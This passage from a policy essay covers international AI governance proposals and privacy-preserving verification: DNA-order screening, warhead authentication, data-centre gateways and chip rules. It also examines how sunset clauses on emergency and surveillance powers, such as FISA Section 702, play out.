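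Plan A handles most holdouts fairly well while its members keep advancing, because an outsider without advanced chips would fall behind. A few countries matter much more than the rest, including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Friedman complains that the plan treats Taiwan as a side issue. China claims the island, so a dispute over which government should register its chip factories could stop the negotiations. The plan also assumes it will take about ten years before anyone can build computing power that governments cannot track. After that, holdouts would become more dangerous.

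The halt MIRI proposes would give other countries time to catch up, because the leaders would stop advancing. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would reach their level in perhaps a couple of years. They think the two powers could persuade or suppress the others. That is plausible if a country imports its chips and has no nuclear weapons. But disrupting a Russian project would risk nuclear war, and North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through 20 years of UN sanctions.

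## Can compliance be checked without mass surveillance?

Somebody has to detect who is breaking the rules, whether rivals restrain one another or a single authority restrains them all. Bostrom's "freedom tags" would do this by monitoring everybody all the time. Most objections to the tags concern liberty, but monitoring everybody is also a poor way to find a rare offender.

### Why watching everyone works badly

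Suppose that one person in a million, out of 8 billion, is plotting a massacre. That makes 8,000 plotters. Suppose too that an automated monitor recognises every one of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, which would be extraordinarily good for a test of people's intentions. Then:

Innocent people flagged = (8,000,000,000 − 8,000) × 0.001 ≈ 8,000,000

Chance that a flagged person is a plotter = 8,000 ÷ 8,008,000 ≈ 0.1%

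The error rate would have to fall to about one in a million for even half of the flags to be right. Without that reduction, a monitor that screened everyone afresh each day could produce 8 million false alarms daily.

The system could still be workable. At ten minutes per alarm, about 170,000 officers could clear 8 million alarms in a day, which is affordable for a scheme that Bostrom estimates would cost over $1 trillion a year. But ten minutes of video will rarely show whether someone handling laboratory equipment is a biologist or a terrorist, and nearly every search would intrude on an innocent person. A monitor that missed 1 per cent of plotters would also leave 80 at large, and a single plotter with a sufficiently deadly pathogen is enough to cause a catastrophe.

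Inspecting facilities is much easier than mass surveillance. The IAEA checks about 1,300 nuclear sites. A false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce one or two false alarms, and even a rate of one in 20 would produce only 65, which inspectors could resolve by going back. Checks like these work when dangerous activity has to pass through a few places, such as chip factories, large data centres or companies that make DNA to order, but they don't catch people who can avoid those places.

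### Revealing one answer

Inspecting a few sites can still expose too much, as the Baruch Plan's inspections would have done. Structured transparency is meant to avoid this by revealing only the answer to an agreed question. An airport sniffer dog, for example, can indicate that a bag contains no explosives without showing anyone what is inside.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, explain why this is usually hard. Facts come in bundles, so a customer who proves their age with a driving licence also discloses their name and address. Whoever receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Handing the data to a trusted overseer only creates another party that somebody has to oversee. They divide the task into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter:

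| Component | What it provides | In a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work out more than the sender meant to tell | Leaving sensitive details out |
| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The signature |
| Output verification | Nobody has altered the result on the way | The wax seal |
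| Flow governance | Only agreed parties can change how the information is used | A safe that only the recipient can open |

Cryptography can now provide several of these at once, which paper documents rarely could. But Trask and colleagues warn that a precise flow of information isn't necessarily a good one, and that we should always ask "ideal for whom?" For example, a government could use the same tools to find dissidents efficiently while learning nothing about anyone else.

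The engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested the name, applies the idea to security in *Security without Dystopia*. AI systems in a sealed computing environment would search rich data for signs of a bomb plot or a biological attack and report only specific threats. Human investigators could make only a limited number of queries. Filters would block questions unrelated to a case, records would become inaccessible after a set time, and deeper searches would need approval from several keyholders.

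A query budget is a strong protection, because even a corrupt agency could not look into everybody. But it also limits how many plotters investigators can find. If they could examine 80,000 people a year and had no way to rank the 8 million flagged above, they would find about 80 of the 8,000 plotters. Someone would still be collecting data on the whole population, and a later government could loosen the filters.

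Drexler's examples from arms control are more convincing. The United States and the Soviet Union left their missile silos visible to each other's satellites and accepted inspections with limits on frequency and access. Each side could confirm the other's compliance and still keep its own other secrets.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and some of what they could order is dangerous. A screener has to compare each order with a list of hazards, but the order may be a trade secret and the list could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free system launched in 2022, compares the two without showing either. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe the process:

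1. Scientists add a hazard to the database as short fragments. The database stores only a scrambled version of each fragment, called a hash.
2. When a customer places an order, the DNA maker's software cuts the sequence into fragments.
3. The software disguises each fragment with a random number and sends it to a set of key servers. They apply a secret key without learning what the fragment is.
4. The software removes the disguise and is left with a hash of the fragment made with the servers' key.
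5. The database looks for matching hashes. It replies that the order is accepted, needs an alert or must be refused, and it signs a dated certificate of the check.

The standard way to carry out steps 3 and 4 is to raise numbers to powers. The software turns a fragment into a number m, picks a random number β and sends mᵝ. The servers hold the secret key k and return mᵝᵏ. The software then undoes β, which leaves mᵏ. This keeps k hidden from the software and m hidden from the servers. The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work out k from mᵏ.

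If the hashing did not use a secret key, anyone could hash every likely fragment and compare the results until they had reconstructed the order or the list. The servers prevent this by limiting how many fragments they will process. Each server holds only a share of the key. In the published example, any three of the five servers can do the calculation, so two can be offline. The system regularly replaces the shares, so a thief would have to break into three servers between one replacement and the next.

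Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA that companies in America, Europe and China had made. It would have refused about 0.4 per cent of the genes, and every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. They expected fewer than 100 initial refusals a day worldwide, some to laboratories that could then show a permit. That is far fewer than the 8 million false alarms from watching everyone. The trial measured wrongful refusals but provides much less evidence about how many dangerous orders would get through.

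In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the servers could not confirm who was contacting them, which could have let an attacker evade the limits that protect the hazard list. They did not break the cryptography, and SecureDNA fixed the weakness in a later version. Sherman and colleagues also point out that one foundation generates the key, issues the certificates and releases the software. Splitting the key therefore protects users much better against a hacked server than against the foundation.

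A larger weakness is that screening is not universal. Members of an industry consortium voluntarily screen an estimated 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis, but people can order from a company that does not screen or use their own machine. Better mathematics will not close that gap, but a law requiring every company and machine to screen could close much of it without exposing anybody's research.

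### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

A treaty that required states to dismantle nuclear warheads would face a similar problem. Inspectors need to know that a warhead is real, or the host could dismantle dummies and hide the originals, but the host cannot let them see the design. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks had prevented practical use of warhead authentication for more than 50 years.

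One approach is an information barrier, a machine that measures a warhead and displays only "valid" or "invalid". But neither side trusts the machine, because the host might have rigged it to approve dummies and the inspectors might have rigged it to record secrets.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, avoid electronics by using detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Their method is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, and it works by comparison:

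1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead, perhaps from a missile in service, and the host presents other items that it says are identical.
2. In private, the host prepares several sets of detectors. Each already holds the negative of the reference warhead's neutron image, with more bubbles where the warhead blocks more neutrons.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set goes with which item.
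4. A neutron beam passes through each item and adds its image to the negative.
5. Both sides count the bubbles.

At each point, the host preloads N − R bubbles, where N is the agreed total and R is the number the reference warhead would produce there. An identical warhead adds R, so the total is N everywhere, apart from random noise. The inspectors see a flat image that they could have predicted. A dummy adds a different number, so its outline begins to show. A host that cheats therefore risks revealing information as well as being caught.

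The host could falsify the negatives to match its dummies, so the inspectors assign the detectors at random. With ten items and a 10 per cent chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, Philippe and colleagues calculate that a cheat would escape detection at most 19 per cent of the time. A second independent round would reduce this to about 4 per cent.

This method of checking warheads against a reference was tested on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, not on warheads, and could tell altered patterns from the original. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) says that every method of this type depends on the reference being genuine. If the reference is a dummy, identical dummies pass.

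The test also cannot find a warhead that the host never presents. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a protocol for tracking declared warheads without disclosing sensitive operational data. No treaty uses the protocol, and New START has lapsed, so the lack of a treaty now looks like a bigger obstacle than the physics.

### What inspectors can verify about AI

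Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements. Under the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, for example, they used neutron readings to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable test can yet detect the harm an AI system might do. Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore focus on chips and what they are computing.

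Some rough checks already exist. Ansari reports that cloud companies routinely record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software has used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and even at that accuracy the software would mislabel about 500 jobs in 10,000. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from electricity use. Ansari also finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model, are among the least developed.

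*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers ways to check where exported chips are, who is using them and for what. These methods would detect violations and leave enforcement to governments. The paper suggests treating export controls as a trial run for wider agreements, which is sensible because the methods would be tested against real smugglers.

The closest equivalent to SecureDNA for data centres is a design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They propose a gateway on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world:

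1. The gateway removes places where an operator could hide a message, such as the exact timing of data packets.
2. It makes a hash of everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original data.
3. A simple optical splitter copies the outgoing hashes to the operator, who can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks it without showing the inspectors the data.

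The aim is to make it infeasible to run a secret job and get the results out. The two sides need not agree to trust any single processor, which matters because even experts cannot be sure that a chip has no hidden flaw. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, inspectors making 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it, however large the data centre. If it misreported only one in a million, that chance would fall to about 0.3 per cent, and inspectors would need roughly 3 million checks to raise it to 95 per cent. Random checks are much better at exposing routine cheating than a single small theft.

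In June 2026 the gateway was still a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Step 4, repeating an AI computation exactly, is harder, and they leave it to others. The same calculation can give slightly different results each time, and an operator could hide information in the differences. Somebody would also have to guard the building against secret transmitters and decide which computations break the rules. The gateway cannot detect undeclared data centres.

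There are many proposals for checking compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the verification and enforcement measures in eight draft AI agreements, one of which lists up to 100 measures. But privacy becomes much harder to protect once an agreement restricts research as well as computing, as MIRI's proposed halt would, because the evidence is then in people's notebooks, conversations and heads. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check such limits and includes privacy concerns among their drawbacks.

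### The quarrel over chip rules

Critics called Plan A's registration and inspection rules for chips a global panopticon. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that American law already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register, undergo inspections and prove that their stock is secure. Doctors and patients face paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and people who don't make or handle these drugs hardly notice the rules.

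Alexander adds that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. He also notes that the Trump administration introduced chip rules in January 2026, including identity checks on buyers and their customers, and that no one called these rules the end of freedom.

The comparison is fair for factories and data centres, but it is less reassuring about ordinary users, because pharmacies must also record each sale of these medicines in a database that every doctor in the state can consult.

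Alexander concedes that Plan A includes two real restrictions. After 2030, it would ban the training of new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, though nobody would search for existing copies. It might also restrict consumer hardware. Training one leading model would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret. But if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its present level, the plan would limit it through tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI.

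The second option worries people who own powerful home computers. Training AI and drawing graphics both involve multiplying large grids of numbers, so a chip designed to block AI training might draw graphics badly, or might have to monitor what its owner was computing. Regulators could instead restrict only the features that make AI chips unusually fast at this work. That seems practical today, but it will get harder as ordinary hardware improves.

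The technology writer Ramez Naam, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that Plan A's creators want to prevent authoritarianism. But he thinks their proposals "violate at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Mowshowitz replies that equating limits on computing with the worst governments in history is hyperbole, and that much of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming soon. Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure, suggests that both camps agree in advance on warning signs that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement.

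*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A's optical taps would let governments read nearly all AI use. Since the plan also bans new open-weight models, people could not escape the taps by running an equally good model at home. If most work and much private thought comes to involve AI, the taps would give governments access to almost everything.

Under Plan A's "zero data retention", companies would keep no record of what some users ask. But the strict version would cover at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. A weaker version would cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. If all three limits were reached, full privacy would apply to about one-millionth of the computing capacity. Plan A has almost no mechanisms to make governments respect users' privacy, though it has elaborate ones to stop either power from leaving the deal.

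One of Plan A's creators replied that the plan would still work without the open-weight ban and with a much larger share of private use. If so, the plan should include both changes, because the ban and the taps together would cause most of the harm that critics fear.

A gateway that reported only hashes would answer part of the criticism, since foreign inspectors would not see what users wrote and would learn almost nothing about them. But Cankaya and colleagues' design requires the operator to store the original data for as long as the agreement demands, which conflicts with zero data retention. The users' own government could order the company to hand over that data. Nobody has yet shown how to verify all of a data centre's work without keeping a record of what its customers said.

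Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that Plan A's checks are meant to catch governments that break the deal, not to prevent governments from abusing their own citizens. The AI Futures Project answers in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the American government can already see into data centres, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see the same information. That is a good argument for publishing how companies train their models, but it is weaker for users' conversations, which nobody proposes to publish. A permanent tap is also easier to abuse than a legal power that officials must invoke each time, because a company can challenge an order in court.

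### Watching the watchers

The AI Futures Project's answer resembles one the novelist David Brin gave in *The Transparent Society* (1998). Brin predicted that cheap cameras would spread rapidly, and warned that laws reserving surveillance for the authorities might give people only an illusion of privacy. He wanted citizens to have the same power to watch officials that officials have to watch them. People could then catch anyone who abused surveillance, and would keep a core of privacy because they could see who was violating it.

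In 2008 the security expert Bruce Schneier called David Brin's idea of mutual surveillance a myth, arguing that it ignores differences in power. If a police officer demands to see your papers, seeing the officer's papers in return does not make you equals, because the officer can arrest you. Brin rejected this description of his view. Filming the police has exposed some abuses, but a recording helps only if a court, an employer or voters will act on it.

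Reciprocal transparency therefore suits the United States and China better than a citizen and a state, because each government can retaliate if it discovers that the other is cheating. A citizen who discovers that officials have been reading their messages needs an independent institution to act on it.

Another way to restrain the agencies that monitor compliance is to split the information needed to identify someone between them. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system for tracing AI agents to their owners, which they planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that deal with an agent can confirm that a verified person or organisation is behind it but cannot find out who. For individuals, the Ministry of Public Security checks the owner's identity and gives the State Information Center, a separate agency,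 only a reference number. The Center knows which agents belong to that number but not whose number it is, and the ministry does not know which agents the person owns. To identify an agent's owner, a legal authority must order the Center to reveal the number and then order the ministry to name the person it belongs to.

This protects owners from companies, and from a leak or a dishonest official at either agency. He and his colleagues, some of whom work for institutions that run the system, acknowledge that it does not protect owners from the Chinese state, which can compel both agencies. The barrier is legal rather than cryptographic. Threshold cryptography would resist abuse better, although the state would probably appoint the keyholders. The two agencies also keep separate logs that nobody can currently combine, so no auditor can follow a trace from start to finish. The system does not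 notify the person identified.

He and colleagues warn that officials who first use the tracing power against serious crime might later extend it to minor infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Splitting the data between two agencies would not prevent this if the law allowed more kinds of request. They recommend an independent oversight body, published statistics, and regular reviews with expiry dates for the tracing power, but none of these is yet part of the system.

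## Do sunset clauses bring emergency powers to an end?

Expiry dates were among the safeguards that He and colleagues recommended for China's power to trace AI agents. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. A legislature can already repeal any law whenever it likes, but repeal takes time and votes, and many old laws survive because nobody gets round to removing them. A sunset clause requires people who want to keep a power to build a majority for it, so opponents only have to block renewal.

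Such laws are common. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that they make up a significant part of the business of the US Congress. How much they restrain anyone depends on what it takes to renew them:

- Automatic expiry. The power ends, and its supporters must pass a new law to get it back.
- Renewal by simple majority. One vote extends the power for another term. In Congress this is hard to tell apart from automatic expiry, because an extension requires an Act, but the Act can be a single line that changes a date.
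- Renewal by rising majorities. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days. The National Assembly can extend it for up to three months at a time, by an ordinary majority at first and by 60 per cent of its members after that. In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a steeper version, in which the required majority climbs to 80 per cent.
- A measured condition. The power ends when some number crosses a line. Extended unemployment benefits in the United States work like this, and stop when a state's unemployment rate falls far enough. No politician has to vote, but whoever does the measuring gains influence.

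### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose a power has a term of T years and each attempt to renew it succeeds with probability r. It certainly lasts one term, lasts a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on:

Expected life = T × (1 + r + r² + …) = T ÷ (1 − r)

A four-year power that lawmakers renew 90 per cent of the time lasts 40 years on average. Its chance of being renewed five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. About half of such powers would end within 28 years, but a few very long-lived ones raise the average.

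| Chance of each renewal | Expected life of a four-year power | Chance of surviving five renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 years | 3% |
| 75% | 16 years | 24% |
| 90% | 40 years | 59% |
| 98% | 200 years | 90% |

Shorter terms help less than one might expect. A one-year power with a 90 per cent chance of renewal each year lasts ten years on average. But lawmakers who face the same vote every year may stop paying attention, and if the chance of renewal rises to 98 per cent, the average becomes 50 years. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal directly lowers the chance of renewal. If that chance fell from 90 per cent to 70, then 50, and then stayed at 30, a four-year power would last about 12 years on average and have a 3 per cent chance of surviving five renewals.

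In practice, renewing an emergency power makes the next renewal harder to refuse, because agencies build their work around the power. But a scandal can suddenly make refusal popular.

### The PATRIOT Act

Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. At the first review, Congress kept all 16, making 14 permanent and extending the other two to the end of 2009, as Vote Smart's *PATRIOT Act Reauthorization* records. The House agreed by 251 votes to 174 in December 2005, according to The New American, a magazine that opposed the Act, and the Senate by 89 to 10 the following March.

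The two provisions that remained temporary were Section 215, which let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage case, and roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. A 2004 "lone wolf" provision, which allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to any group, had the same expiry date. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions, some for only a few months. In 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that it had not yet used the lone-wolf power in an investigation, but Congress kept renewing the power for another decade.

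The outcome changed only after Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The three provisions lapsed on 1 June 2015. Congress restored them a day later in the USA FREEDOM Act, which put new limits on collection.

They lapsed again on 15 March 2020, more than 18 years after the two oldest were enacted, this time largely through disorganisation. The House had passed one bill and the Senate another, a 77-day extension, but the House left town without voting on the Senate's bill, as the digital-rights group EFF explained. A year later Congress had still not revived the powers.

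Even so, Liu explains that investigators can still use the powers in cases that began before the expiry date, or for offences that took place before it. For everything else, the law went back to its October 2001 wording, which let them demand records from only four kinds of business, including vehicle-rental companies.

### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which dates from 2008, let American agencies collect foreigners' messages from communications companies without a separate court order for each target. A special court approved the procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies had nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). They also collected messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant. Critics in both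 parties had wanted a warrant requirement for almost two decades, and the FBI's repeated breaches of its own search rules strengthened their case.

| Date | Decision | House | Senate | New expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Renewed | 301–118 | 73–23 | End of 2017 |
| January 2018 | Renewed | 256–164 | 65–34 | End of 2023 |
| December 2023 | Extended within the defence bill | 310–118 | 87–13 | 19 April 2024 |
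| April 2024 | Renewed with changes | 273–147 | 60–34 | April 2026 |
| 30 April 2026 | Short extension | 261–111 | Passed | 12 June 2026 |
| 11 June 2026 | Extension rejected | 198–218 | No vote | None |

These renewals were usually when Congress amended the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. In April 2024 the sunset clause forced a debate, but its deadline also helped to cut that debate short. A warrant requirement failed in the House on a tie of 212 to 212, according to Communications Daily's *House Approves FISA Extension as Warrant Provision Narrowly Fails* (2024). A narrower requirement lost in the Senate by 42 to 50. Voting there on final passage began 15 minutes before the deadline, Fortune (2024) reported. *FISA Section 702*, by the campaign group EPIC, blames fear of the deadline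 and White House pressure for the defeat of the narrower requirement and other reforms.

In April 2026 the House voted down a five-year FISA renewal and an 18-month one that President Trump had demanded. Congress then extended the deadline to the end of the month (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The House next passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). But Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, and the Senate sent back a 45-day extension instead.

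Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats who had long supported Section 702 turned against renewing it. On 5 June seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate (CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026)). Six days later the House rejected a short extension, with 19 Republicans voting against it (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June for the first time.

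Collection continued because orders already in force last until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. Companies must still obey existing directives and are still legally protected when they do. Once the orders expire, agencies will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

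*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the law was still expired in late November and that collection could continue until 17 March 2027. Some supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expected "a very different 702" if the renewal did not pass by then (Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close. So far the lapse has improved the reformers' bargaining position but has not ended any surveillance.

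That is still more than they could have achieved by trying to repeal the law. A simple majority in one chamber was enough to refuse a renewal, but Trump could have vetoed a repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

Jason Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) argues that renewal of a temporary law depends less on the policy itself than on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply if it lapsed. This partly fits 2026, when refusing renewal had little immediate effect because existing orders had nine months to run. But the court had given a similar approval in 2024, and Congress still renewed the law. The difference in 2026 was distrust of the official who would oversee the law.

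### Emergencies and a pandemic law

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 contains a much weaker sunset clause. When an American president declares a national emergency, more than 100 special powers in other laws become available. The declaration expires after a year unless the president publishes a notice to continue it. The president therefore decides whether to keep the powers, and r is close to 1. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents had renewed it 46 times by the end of 2025.

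The two chambers of Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such "legislative vetoes" unconstitutional. Since 1985 a resolution to end an emergency has needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

In early 2019 the House voted by 245 to 182, and the Senate by 59 to 41, to end the emergency that Trump had declared to fund a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of overriding him. Congress did end the covid emergency in April 2023, but President Biden had already planned to end it the following month. The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would restore a real sunset clause by ending any emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

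Britain's emergency Coronavirus Act 2020 lapsed roughly on schedule. Parliament passed it in under a week, with a two-year limit on most of its powers and a Commons vote every six months on whether to renew it. MPs voted to renew it by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March, then approved it a third time without a count. Most of the remaining temporary powers expired in March 2022. Ministers extended a few for six months, and Parliament made some useful ones permanent, such as the power to hold court hearings remotely.

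The sunset clause worked, but the powers were easy to let expire because vaccines had arrived and the government no longer wanted most of them. The lockdown rules in England were also made mainly under a public health Act of 1984, which has no expiry date and remains available for the next pandemic.

### What makes a review real

A renewal vote can restrain an emergency power only if lawmakers have time to examine the power, know how officials have used it, and are free to refuse renewal. The legal scholar Antonios Kouroutakis, in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), values sunset clauses partly because they return a decision to parliament after the executive has taken the lead in a crisis. This works if the deadline falls after the panic has passed and the review starts well before the deadline. Extensions of ten or 45 days, like those of spring 2026, leave lawmakers little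 time to do more than debate the next extension.

Lawmakers also need evidence. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), treats temporary laws as a way to learn, which requires someone to evaluate them before they expire. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The PATRIOT Act supports her doubt, since the most important facts about Section 215 came from Snowden, not from any of the renewals. When Section 702 lapsed in 2026, the government had still not published the surveillance court's March order. Making publication a condition of renewal would answer at least part of Kysar's objection, because officials who wanted to keep the power would have a reason to release the evidence.

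How freely a legislature can refuse to renew emergency powers depends partly on how the law is drafted. British MPs reviewing the Coronavirus Act could keep all its remaining temporary provisions or reject them all, so anyone who wanted to reject the detention powers also had to vote against help for the health service. Canada's parliament had a simpler choice in 2007, when two counter-terrorism powers from 2001, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning before a judge, came up for renewal together. The House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing the powers, which the police had barely used. Parliament brought both back in 2013.

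John Ip studied sunset clauses in counter-terrorism law and found a mixed record, but thought the clauses could still be worthwhile if they prompted a serious review. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study of ordinary regulation in US states and similarly concludes that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. The study measured economic gains, so it provides little evidence about emergencies, when voting against renewal is much more frightening.

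### When expiry releases the hazard

Canada could let its emergency powers lapse because little seemed to depend on them. But a sunset clause on powers to control a catastrophic technology may remove the public's protection along with the controller's power.

On a smaller scale, a sunset clause has ended safeguards that almost nobody in Congress had voted to end. After 2007 the US government required about 3,200 sites that held dangerous chemicals to guard against theft and attack. It inspected the sites and checked their staff against a terrorist watch list. In July 2023 the House voted by 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. Inspectors lost their right to enter the sites, and the checks against the watch list stopped.

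A power that must be renewed every four years, with a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time, has a 41 per cent chance of lapsing within five renewals. That chance will seem too low to someone who fears abuse of the power and far too high to someone who fears a stolen pathogen. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal makes this conflict worse, because it raises the chance of a lapse to 97 per cent in the example above.

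The harm a lapse does depends on whether its effects can be undone. The one-day lapse of 2015 did no obvious harm. A one-day lapse in a ban on publishing dangerous AI models could have permanent effects, because thousands of people could download a model and keep it after the ban returned. Gomes reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run compressed models on ordinary computers.

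The most promising remedy is to separate the prohibition from the powers used to enforce it. A ban on training AI above some limit could have no expiry date, while the power to inspect without a warrant, demand customer records or switch off chips remotely would lapse every few years unless lawmakers renewed it. If they refused, breaking the limit would still be a crime, and investigators could still go to a judge with evidence about a particular suspect. If Section 702 lapsed, the government could similarly fall back on the older system of individual court orders.

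A prohibition is much less useful if nobody can find violations, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. The ordinary powers that remain after the emergency powers expire would have to be strong enough to catch a serious violator, even if more slowly. If they aren't, lawmakers will feel unable to refuse renewal, and the sunset clause will no longer limit the emergency powers.

Staggered expiry dates would limit the effect of a missed deadline, because a quarrel in one year would remove only one enforcement power. A wind-down period would also help. For a year after a failed vote, inspectors might continue existing inspections but start no new kinds of surveillance. Lawmakers could also let an official's mandate expire but keep the power itself, which would have suited the Democrats who objected mainly to Pulte.

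People do not necessarily go back to what they did before when a temporary measure expires. The Asilomar moratorium ended with containment rules ready to replace it. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can also affect behaviour after they expire, including behaviour that does not depend on enforcement. A laboratory might keep its locks and staff checks out of habit. But an agency could equally keep the databases and technical skills it built under an expired surveillance power.

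### Sunsets for AI

Some AI laws already have expiry dates, and they follow the usual pattern of renewal. A 2024 Utah law that requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI was due to lapse in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power, for five years from August 2024, to change parts of the law, including the threshold at which a model counts as a systemic risk. That power renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, so, unlike with an ordinary sunset clause, the burden falls on those who want the power to end.

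Frequent review suits AI rules because the technology changes quickly. According to a figure Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. A rule based on the cost or size of models in one year may be useless or needlessly strict a few years later. For the same reason, a ten-year term can be close to permanent. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which by its end would have covered systems that nobody could foresee when it was drafted.

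Campaigners for a halt to advanced AI development have moved from proposing a length of time to proposing conditions for ending the halt. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company paused. The institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Such a ban has no set end date, so nobody can simply wait for it to expire. But someone has to judge when scientists agree, and if no one is given that job, the ban may last forever or end when a government declares that consensus has been reached.

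A different design puts the expiry date on permission to use the technology, so the technology switches off unless someone renews the permission. Buterin's weekly signatures and the expiring chip licences in *Resourced Authority* work this way. This protects the public from a lapse in oversight, but gives great power to whoever decides on renewal. The safest design would combine expiring permissions for the most dangerous uses with an expiring mandate for the body that grants them, and would set out in advance what happens if the mandate ends first.

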